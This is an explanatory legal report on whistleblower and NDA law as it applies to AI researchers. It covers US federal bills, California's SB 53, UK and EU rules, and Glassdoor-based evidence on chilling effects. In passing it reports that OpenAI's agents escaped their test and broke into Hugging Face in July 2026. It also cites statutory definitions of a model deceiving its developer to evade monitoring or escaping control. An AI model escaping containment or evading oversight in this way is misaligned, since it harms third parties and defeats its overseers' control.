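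The immunity has two limits that matter for AI. First, it covers claims under trade secret law but does not mention breach of contract, and most of what an employee's NDA covers is not a trade secret. Courts can refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime, but this protection is less certain than a statutory one. Second, the immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so Ruth could not rely on it if she gave a government testing institute the record of a dangerous but lawful model's behavior.

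### Working conditions and sexual harassment

American labor law protects some speech to the public. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, unionized or not, the right to act together over pay and working conditions. They can discuss these with colleagues, unions, the National Labor Relations Board and the press.

In February 2023 the Board applied this right to severance agreements. McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, had permanently laid off 11 employees and offered them severance in return for broad promises of confidentiality and nondisparagement. The Board ruled that the hospital broke the law by offering those terms, whether or not anyone signed them. A federal appeals court agreed in 2024 that the agreements were unlawful but did not endorse the Board's wider reasoning.

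No later Board decision appears to have overruled *McLaren Macomb*, but it now has less practical force. The Board's general counsel decides which cases to bring, and in February 2025 the acting general counsel withdrew guidance that interpreted the decision broadly. A Board with different members could also return to the older, more permissive rule.

The decision would help AI researchers less than it would help nurses. The Act excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors, and many senior researchers supervise people. It also protects speech about the job rather than the product. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled against television technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programs but didn't mention their contract dispute with it. A researcher who told a newspaper that her company's model was unsafe for the public might lose too. She would have a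 stronger argument if she and her colleagues were protesting the clauses that stopped them from speaking, because those clauses are terms of their employment.

The Speak Out Act of 2022 applies to workers of any rank, but only in disputes over sexual assault or sexual harassment. In those disputes, courts can't enforce a nondisclosure or nondisparagement clause that the person agreed to before the dispute arose. Someone who signed such a clause on joining a company can therefore tell anyone, including a reporter, that her manager later harassed her. If she settles the claim and promises silence in the settlement, the Act doesn't cover that promise, because the dispute has already arisen. The Act also doesn't forbid employers to keep using the clauses.

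### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

None of these laws deals with AI specifically. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security.

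Under the bill, a reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong. The person can go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. The bill does not mention the press.

Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. She could win her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that Congress has protected workers industry by industry before, including in nuclear energy and aviation. The bill borrows its procedure from the aviation law,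 under which the employee only has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

The part about dangers would change the law most. Tech Policy Press gives the example of an employee warning a government body that OpenAI's agents might break out of their test and reach Hugging Face, as they did in July 2026. It is unclear whether current federal law would have protected that employee. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal employees, under which courts consider the likelihood, timing and severity of the harm. A small chance of a very large disaster could qualify.

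Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the company's poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any token measure. This may overstate the burden, since the bill protects reports of conduct that the person reasonably believes is a violation. But a researcher who has passed a bad test result to senior managers may not know what they did with it, which makes it hard to form a reasonable belief about their response.

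Under the bill, no contract, company policy or condition of employment can waive or alter its rights and remedies, and the employer cannot insist on arbitration first. Gitau and colleagues read this as preventing a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who has made a protected disclosure, though the text would be clearer if it mentioned suits for breach of contract. The bill also lets companies keep issuing NDAs that seem to forbid such disclosures, so Gitau and colleagues propose a ban like Rule 21F-17 on imposing or threatening to enforce any agreement that someone could reasonably understand to restrict a report.

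The bill has other gaps that matter particularly in AI. It defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, so it would not stop a company from punishing METR's staff, whom it does not pay, for reporting what they saw while testing its model. It covers violations of federal law but not of state AI laws such as California's SB 53. It grants whistleblowers double their lost pay but does not mention equity, which makes up roughly half of an Anthropic engineer's compensation, according to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite.

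The bill has made little progress on its own. Grassley and five senators from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025, and Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists no action after that date. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. This year's defense bill has faced more difficulty than usual. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. On November 12, Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure, according to Ioanes (2026) in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*. If the whistleblower provisions do not pass before this Congress ends in January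 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Britain

British law already does much of what the American bill proposes. Since the late 1990s, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 has voided any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent the worker from making a "protected disclosure". The section applies to settlements as well as employment contracts. It protects employees, agency workers and many contractors, including after they leave, but not people who are genuinely self-employed.

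The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and, most importantly for AI, danger to any individual's health or safety. The danger does not have to be illegal or arise in Britain. A test result showing that a model could help people make a pathogen might well qualify.

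The statute covers harm that has happened, is happening or is "likely", and in at least one leading case the judge took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% could fail that test even if they believe 5% is far too high. The statute also protects only disclosures of information. Calling a safety policy weak is an opinion, so a clause like the one at Google DeepMind could still forbid it.

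The protection depends on whom the worker tells. Reports to an employer or legal adviser qualify most easily. A report to a regulator on the government's list is protected if the worker reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and within the regulator's responsibilities, though no regulator on the list is dedicated to AI safety. If she goes to a newspaper, she must also not be acting for personal gain, and speaking to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. She must have already told her employer or the regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious matters.

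The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds protection mainly for harassment and discrimination. Since April 2026, whistleblowing law has explicitly covered reports of sexual harassment. Another section will void any agreement that stops a worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. It does not restrict whom the worker may tell, but it will not help someone whose only concern is a dangerous model. Ministers can exempt certain agreements, probably including some that the worker asks for. The government did not expect this section to take effect before 2027.

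British law also requires independent advice before a worker can validly settle most statutory employment claims. This may be why Anthropic paid for a lawyer for Neel Nanda, whose agreement made an exception for British whistleblowing law. If so, the payment is weaker evidence of the company's generosity.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection. Since August 2, 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

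The directive covers more people than the British or American rules. It applies to employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. An outside evaluator testing a model under contract would have a good argument for protection, which the American bill would not provide. But each EU country applies the directive through its own law. A researcher in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it, even if her company sold its models in Europe.

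A protected report must concern a breach, which can include lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of the EU rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Ruth's company may have broken the Act if it skipped an evaluation, but probably did not if a model failed a test and the company then dealt with the problem properly.

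People can report a breach within the company, to a national authority or to the EU's AI Office, which has its own channel for whistleblowers. They can go public if they have told an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. They can also go public immediately if they reasonably believe the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or an authority would not deal with it effectively.

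No agreement can waive these rights. Someone who reports or publishes under the directive's conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality promise or disclosing trade secrets, provided she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She could therefore reveal that the company had skipped an evaluation, but might lose the protection if she also published its training methods.

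### Lawful dangers and the public

Suppose Ruth's model failed a test, the danger is real, and the company has broken no law by carrying on. The table shows whether each rule would protect her if she revealed this.

| Rule | Telling an authority | Telling a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No, because it requires a possible securities violation | No |
| Trade secret immunity | No, because it requires a suspected violation | No |
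| *McLaren Macomb* | Only if the danger is also about working conditions | Only if the danger is also about working conditions |
| Speak Out Act | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | No |
| British whistleblowing law | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger | Sometimes, usually after reporting it elsewhere |
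| EU directive | Only if the company's conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | Only in that case, and under further conditions |

There are good reasons to report concerns to authorities rather than to the public. Officials can check a claim and keep hazardous details secret, and a mistaken report does less damage if it isn't published. But if the company has broken no law, the regulator may have no power to intervene. Customers, investors and voters could still act, but Ruth has promised not to tell them. Legislators are a partial exception, since they can change the law, and the American bill would let her approach them.

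Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. They call it unprecedented in the United States to let employees take a concern directly to the public. Most private-sector whistleblower laws do not protect such disclosures, but the law for federal employees can. In 2003 the air marshal Robert MacLean told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some long flights during a hijacking alert. The government fired him, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that federal law had not removed his whistleblower protection. A federal official who tests AI models could therefore have more freedom to warn the press of a danger than an engineer at the company that built them.

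The proposal excludes classified information. Like William Saunders's scheme for public warnings, it would also need an exception for hazardous technical details, since these may not be classified.

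## State laws in the United States

Some states have gone further than Congress. After the harassment scandals of 2017, several barred employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct, and some of these laws let people speak to anyone, including journalists. In 2025 California passed a law on advanced AI. It protects some warnings about dangers that don't involve illegal conduct, but only if the person warns officials or someone inside the company.

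### California's limits on secret settlements

California's Senate Bill 820 voids terms that prevent a person from disclosing the facts behind certain claims in settlements made on or after January 1, 2019. The original law covered sexual assault, sexual harassment, and workplace harassment or discrimination based on sex (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 820*, 2018), so a settlement could still bar disclosure of race or age discrimination. SB 331, the Silenced No More Act, extended the ban to those claims for agreements signed on or after January 1, 2022.

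Employers can still keep the settlement amount secret. Claimants can also ask for a term that hides their identity, unless a government agency or public official is a party to the settlement.

The rule covers only claims already filed in court or with a government agency, according to Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1001*. It does not cover settlements reached before anyone files a claim, and it seems not to cover claims settled in private arbitration, which many AI companies' contracts use for disputes.

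### The Silenced No More Act and separation agreements

SB 331 also applies to employees who leave a job without making any claim. Their separation agreements may not prohibit them from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, defines these acts to include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A similar rule applies to nondisparagement clauses that employees must sign to get or keep a job, or to receive a raise or bonus.

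Under California's SB 331, a clause in a separation agreement that restricts what an employee can disclose about workplace conditions must state, in substance, that nothing in the agreement "prevents you from discussing or disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace". Employees who read the agreement will see this statement even if they have never heard of the law.

The employer must also tell a departing employee that she has a right to consult a lawyer, and give her a reasonable time to do so, at least five business days. She can sign sooner, but the employer may not induce her to by threatening to withdraw the offer or by giving better terms to people who sign early. OpenAI's seven-day deadlines would normally have met the minimum, although a court could decide that a reasonable time for a decision about millions of dollars in equity was longer.

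Suppose Ruth, the invented researcher, had accepted her company's separation agreement in California. Under SB 331, she could have told a newspaper that her manager broke the law, whatever the nondisparagement clause said, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe it. That is much more than federal law would generally allow. But SB 331 would not have protected her if she said that the company's safety policy was weak or that a model had failed a test, because neither is unlawful.

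The Act also does not apply to a negotiated settlement of a claim under the state's discrimination law if the employee has filed the claim in court, with an agency, in arbitration or through the employer's own complaint process. A settlement is "negotiated" if the employee agreed voluntarily, received something of value, and had a lawyer or a chance to get one. If she filed in court or with an agency, the rule on secret settlements protects her instead. If she only complained internally or went to arbitration, neither rule seems to apply, and the employer can pay her to stay silent.

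As a result, the settlement Ruth eventually signed could bar her from discussing her manager's offense if it was discrimination and she had complained only inside the company. If the offense was fraud, the settlement probably could not stop her from discussing it, because her claim would not arise under the discrimination law and the exception would not apply. The legislature can hardly have meant to protect disclosures of fraud more than disclosures of discrimination, so a court might decline to read the wording literally.

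Employers may still protect trade secrets, proprietary information, and "confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace". It is unclear whether the phrase about unlawful acts also limits the protection of trade secrets. If it does, an employee could reveal a trade secret that was part of an unlawful act. If not, she would have to describe the act without revealing the secret.

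The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that SB 331 is not retroactive. It therefore does not cover Sarah Wynn-Williams's 2017 severance agreement with Meta.

### Washington, New York and Illinois

Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, passed a stricter law in 2022. Washington State Legislature's *Prohibited nondisclosure and nondisparagement provisions* voids any promise not to discuss conduct that the employee reasonably believed was illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, a wage violation or sexual assault. It also covers conduct "recognized as against a clear mandate of public policy".

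That last phrase could cover some conduct that no statute on the list forbids. Courts usually look for a clear mandate of public policy in constitutions, statutes and earlier judgments, so a researcher could not rely on her own view that releasing a model was reckless. She would have a better argument if the company had concealed a danger that an existing safety law was meant to prevent. The conduct must also have occurred at work or between people who work together, and the company could argue that a danger to the outside world does not meet this requirement.

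In other ways the Washington law is plainly stronger than California's:

- It applies to settlements as well as employment contracts, without an exception for negotiated ones.
- It protects independent contractors, job applicants and former employees.
- It voids promises to hide the existence of a settlement about the listed conduct, though the amount can stay secret.
- An employer breaks the law merely by asking for a forbidden term or threatening to enforce one, and owes at least $10,000 in damages plus legal costs.

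The Washington law covers clauses signed by any resident of the state, so a company cannot avoid it by choosing another state's law in the contract. It also retroactively voids forbidden promises that employees made before June 2022 when they were hired or during their employment, but not those made in settlements of legal claims before that date.

New York limits the penalties a person can face for speaking. The state has restricted secrecy in harassment settlements since 2018 and has widened the law several times, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The law now covers claims of discrimination, harassment and retaliation. A settlement can keep the facts confidential only if the complainant prefers it. The complainant has up to 21 days to consider the confidentiality term and at least seven more to revoke the agreement.

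New York's 2023 amendments make a release of a discrimination claim unenforceable if the agreement requires the claimant to pay a fixed sum or return any of the settlement money if she speaks, or to state that she did not suffer discrimination (New York State Senate, *Nondisclosure agreements*, 2023).

Suppose Ruth had settled a discrimination claim in New York for $475,000 and agreed to repay the money if she criticized the company. Her release of the claim would be unenforceable, so she could still sue over it. Jones Day's *New York State Limits Remedies for Breach of Nondisclosure Provisions* (2023) points out that the company might still have to pay the $475,000. A lawyer who knows this will leave the penalty out. The company could still sue for any loss it could prove, but that is usually much less frightening than a fixed sum like the $50,000 per violation that Wynn-Williams says Meta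 is seeking. The amendments do not help someone whose dispute is about the safety of a model.

Illinois widened its Workplace Transparency Act in August 2025. The Act used to deal mainly with discrimination and harassment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0320* extends it to violations of any state or federal employment law, including wage and workplace safety laws. The changes apply to contracts signed, modified or extended on or after January 1, 2026, according to Schilling, Feczko and Orozco's *Overview of Recent Amendments to the Illinois Workplace Transparency Act*.

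An Illinois employer that wants a departing employee to keep quiet about such a violation must now pay for her silence separately from the release of claims, so she can see how much she is being paid for it. If Ruth's company offered her twelve weeks' pay there, for example, it might have to assign nine weeks to the release and three to confidentiality. Confidentiality must also be the employee's documented preference and benefit both sides. She has 21 days to consider the agreement and seven to revoke it. If she successfully challenges a clause, she can recover her legal costs and the losses it caused her.

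Two provisions of the Illinois law are less tied to employment disputes. The first prohibits contracts that stop an employee from reporting any kind of alleged unlawful conduct to officials. The second protects employees' right to act together over work-related issues from being restricted by contract. The Act defines this right by reference to federal labor law "as it existed on January 19, 2025", the day before President Trump returned to office, so a later change to the federal statute would not narrow it. However, federal labor law often overrides state rules on the same subject.

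### What any employee can report under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as large. The list is probably longer now, because the leading companies have since trained more powerful models.

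Most of SB 53 is about what companies must publish. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and it has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

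SB 53's duties help whistleblowers by making more conduct illegal. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protected employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over them. Before SB 53, a company that skipped a test it had promised to run might have broken no law. If a large developer's published framework now requires that test, skipping it is a violation that any employee can report under section 1102.5.

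The general law forbids an employer's "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting but does not mention contracts. It also exempts an employer's measures to protect trade secrets, according to the text on FindLaw, so an engineer who sends the attorney general a file of training methods along with evidence of a skipped test might lose the law's protection. The federal immunity for secrets revealed in confidence to officials would still protect her from a trade secret suit but wouldn't stop the company from firing her.

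### Covered employees and catastrophic risk

SB 53 gives more protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of model weights that leads to injury or property damage, loss of control that causes death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

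It is hard to tell which employees California's AI law protects as whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI observes that anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk of stolen model weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the people on the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Employees have to guess which reading a court would adopt before deciding whether to speak. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

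Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered employees under SB 53, although AI companies use both to look for dangerous behavior. Workers supplied by a staffing agency may have some protection under the general law, which counts certain client companies as employers. SB 53 also doesn't mention former employees, and it defines covered employees in the present tense.

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if the company has broken no law. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

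- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and from the federal government's lawful activities. It would not protect an engineer who objected to a lawful military use of her company's model. A fall in the value of a company's equity doesn't count as damage to property.

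SB 53's threshold depends more on the size of the harm than on its probability. A 3% chance that a model helps someone kill 1,000 people might well be a "material" risk, while a near certainty that it will contribute to 40 deaths is not a catastrophic risk. British courts may require harm to be more probable than not, so SB 53 gives more protection than British law to a researcher who fears an unlikely disaster, but much less to one who fears a smaller accident.

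The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the threshold as too high and too hard to calculate. It also points out that hundreds of deaths might not count if they occurred at different times and through different channels, because they would not arise from a single incident. The definition also excludes a cyberattack directed by a person, however large. These objections seem right about protection from retaliation. A high threshold makes more sense for duties that cost a company money than for deciding whether an employee may talk to the attorney general.

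### Forbidden contracts and permitted recipients

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The ban also applies to contracts that would block a report under the general whistleblower law. Unlike the general law, this part of SB 53 has no exception for trade secrets, so a covered employee who has to reveal one to explain a danger is better protected than colleagues who aren't covered.

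SB 53's ban does not cover most nondisparagement clauses. A company can still forbid a covered employee to criticize it in public, provided the clause doesn't stop her from reporting to the recipients the law names. These are the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The Institute for Law & AI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that the law does not expressly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent.

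SB 53's list of recipients for protected employee reports omits the Office of Emergency Services, although companies send their incident reports there. The general whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation to the office, because it is a government agency, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also requires the office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public, but this doesn't release outsiders from an NDA.

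An employee's report of a danger may lead to little action if the company has broken no law. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its conduct. But either can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, federal officials or other state agencies. The report would stay out of public records, and officials must consider the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing it.

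Two provisions of SB 53 could weaken these protections. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a secrecy term in a defense contract might override an employee's right to report. It also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The anonymous channel

A large developer must provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can raise these concerns anonymously. It must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, by posting a notice or in writing every year. Luskin (2025) welcomed the channel and the notices in an otherwise critical article.

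SB 53's anonymous reporting channel could help directors who would otherwise hear about safety only from managers. But if only five people knew about a failed test, the company could probably work out who reported it, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" the danger exists. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired her.

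### What a whistleblower can win

If a covered employee sues for retaliation, SB 53 divides the burden of proof much as the federal AI whistleblower bill would. The employee only has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her, and the company must then meet a higher standard of proof. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her attorney's fees.

A whistleblower who sues under SB 53 can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, perhaps to get her job back. The judge must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. This gives whistleblowers a tool comparable to the quick order Meta obtained in Wynn-Williams's case.

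A company that silences or punishes a whistleblower faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 under the general law, according to the Institute for Law & AI, whereas SB 53's penalties for breaking its publication and reporting rules reach $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in about eleven minutes. A well-paid researcher could win much more than that in compensation, so private lawsuits are likely to deter companies more than the fine does. However, SB 53 does not ban forced arbitration, while the federal bill on AI whistleblowers would.

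The Institute for Law & AI also worries that SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, since couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The general law partly addresses this by forbidding an employer to retaliate against an employee because a family member made a protected report. But it wouldn't protect a whistleblower's husband who worked for another AI company.

### The AI laws in New York and Illinois

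California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This description omits whistleblower protections, which California's law includes, so it doesn't show whether the New York and Illinois laws include them.

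General whistleblower laws also protect employees in both states. According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's law is broader than California's in two ways that matter for AI. It covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. Harm to one person can be enough. A contractor in New York who tested a dangerous but lawful model might therefore be better protected than one in California, even without the RAISE Act.

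Under Illinois's Workplace Transparency Act, a contract cannot prohibit reporting unlawful conduct to officials. Once SB 315 takes effect, this protection will cover reports that a company has violated SB 315, but not reports of a danger that the company has handled lawfully.

### Enforcement so far

California's most prominent action against an AI company since SB 53 took effect is about testing rather than contracts. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and in late September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California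 Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in itself. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake. The law's thresholds help explain it, since most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. They would also have limited whistleblowers. A safety tester who foresaw that the agents might escape and attack another company could have reported this as a catastrophic risk only if she had reason to think that the damage might exceed $1 billion or that many people might be hurt.

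Outsiders cannot easily tell how many employees have reported something under SB 53. Their reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and an internal complaint may never leave the company. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized, aggregated information each year about the reports it has reviewed. A low number of reports could mean that companies are behaving well, that employees are afraid, or that few people qualify.

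Companies may have adjusted their policies in response. OpenAI published its revised policy on raising concerns in January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, and the policy covers many harms that the law does not.

### Four speakers

Suppose four people in California know about a dangerous model built by a large frontier developer. A safety tester and a product engineer at the company each want to tell the attorney general. A former employee, who signed a nondisparagement clause in 2025, wants to write an op-ed. A researcher at a nonprofit, who tested the model under an NDA, also wants to tell the attorney general.

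The company violated SB 53 if it skipped a test that its published framework requires, but it broke no law if it ran every test and released the model despite bad results.

The former employee's position in the first version is the hardest to judge. SB 53 doesn't protect op-eds, but it makes skipping the test unlawful, and SB 331 voids clauses that stop people from disclosing conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. Together the two laws might let the former employee tell the public about the skipped test. The company would argue that "unlawful acts in the workplace" means the mistreatment of workers, since SB 331's rule is part of the state's law on employment discrimination. The definition's reference to "any other conduct" favors the employee, but that reading is untested, and an employee who relied on it would risk their own money.

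The general whistleblower law is not limited to violations by a person's own employer, so the nonprofit could not punish its researcher for reporting the developer. But the developer doesn't employ her, so it could still stop giving the nonprofit access to its models and might sue over the NDA. A court could refuse to enforce an agreement that hid a violation of law from the authorities.

| Speaker | The company skipped a required test | The company broke no law |
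|---|---|---|
| Safety tester, to the attorney general | Protected by SB 53 and the general whistleblower law | Protected by SB 53 if she has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger |
| Product engineer, to the attorney general | Protected by the general law, but revealing trade secrets is risky | Not protected, unless a court reads "covered employee" broadly |
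| Former employee, in an op-ed | Possibly protected by SB 331, but not by SB 53 | Not protected |
| Nonprofit's researcher, to the attorney general | Protected from her own employer, but not from losing access to the developer's models | Not protected |

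## Evidence on whether these agreements silence safety concerns

Voiding these agreements helps the public only if someone would have spoken without them. Critics tend to assume that many people would have. Some signers are less sure, and the best statistical evidence comes from ordinary workplaces rather than AI companies.

### What would people have said?

The chilling effect of an agreement is the difference between what people say while it binds them and what they would have said without it if everything else, including their jobs, equity and other promises, had stayed the same. If Ruth, the hypothetical researcher, never publishes her opinion that her old company's safety policy is weak, the reason may be the nondisparagement clause in her settlement, but it may also be that she wants a good reference or has lost interest in the subject.

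Outsiders can occasionally see what an agreement suppressed. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) mentions Pariss Athena, who spoke on a podcast about her experiences of racism at a large tech company. Almost immediately after the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down. She had forgotten that she had signed an NDA as an intern there, and feared legal consequences.

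Researchers usually can't observe the speech an agreement prevents, so they need indirect evidence. They can compare what people say before and after a law or an employer releases them from an agreement, or ask people what they are holding back. An agreement may make critics vaguer or lead them to speak anonymously without reducing their number, so counting critics isn't enough. A large chilling effect also doesn't always mean a large loss to the public, since some of the suppressed statements would have been false or would have revealed something hazardous.

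### Employer reviews after three states limited NDAs

Sockin and colleagues studied what happened after California, New Jersey and Illinois limited the use of NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. The laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020 and left trade secrets protected. The economists looked at reviews on Glassdoor, where people anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. They counted nondisparagement clauses as NDAs because employers often combine the two.

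The economists compared industries where NDAs are more common with those where they are less common, because the same states were also passing other laws against harassment, which would have made a before-and-after comparison misleading. In 2017 data on about 33,000 workers, 41% of those in construction had an NDA, compared with 65% in the information industry and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If NDAs were holding back criticism, the new laws should have lowered ratings most where NDAs were common. So the economists measured how the ratings gap between high-NDA and low-NDA industries changed in the three states, and subtracted the change in that gap elsewhere. Their main estimate uses 3.65 million reviews from 2015 to 2021.

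In an industry where 60% of workers had NDAs, the average rating fell by about 0.16 stars, or nearly 5%. One-star reviews became 16% more common, and five-star reviews 14.5% less common. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "cons" but no more under "pros". Mentions of harassment rose by 22%, though only 1.9% of reviews mentioned it. People who had posted more than one review also became harsher, so new reviewers do not explain the whole change. The economists published a revised version in 2026 with similar results. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives a 6% fall in ratings and a 24% rise in mentions of harassment.

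*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that workplace safety and other working conditions improved after states limited NDAs. This is evidence against another explanation for the lower ratings, that workplaces got worse. If both results hold up, employees complained more while conditions improved. Employers may have started to fix problems they could no longer hide.

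The Glassdoor study has several weaknesses. The economists knew how common NDAs were in each industry but not whether any particular reviewer had signed one. Only three states changed their laws, and the pandemic began soon after the Illinois law took effect. News coverage of NDAs also peaked shortly before the laws changed, and allowing for it reduced the estimated fall in ratings by a fifth. Nobody checked whether the extra criticism was true. The Upjohn Institute reports that ratings fell mainly at bad employers, which would be some reassurance that it was, but the 2022 draft found more negative reviews at employers with above-average ratings.

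The most interesting result for whistleblowing, though one of the least certain, is that sexual harassment charges filed with the EEOC rose by 26% in the three states relative to others. A private contract could not validly forbid these charges even before the new laws, so the rise suggests that NDAs had deterred people from making reports they were entitled to make. But charges by women were already rising before the laws passed, and the increase for women afterward was not statistically significant. Complaints to the federal safety regulator about workplace hazards also seemed to rise, by 43%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change, and the pandemic created new hazards to complain about.

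This is good evidence that broad agreements suppress some criticism, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. A Glassdoor reviewer can criticize a manager quickly and anonymously, without revealing secrets. An AI researcher who wants to warn the public about a failed test has to reveal technical information that the three state laws did not free anyone to disclose. The researcher may also be much easier to identify. But people with millions of dollars in equity have more to lose in a lawsuit than most Glassdoor reviewers do, so a nondisparagement clause might deter them more.

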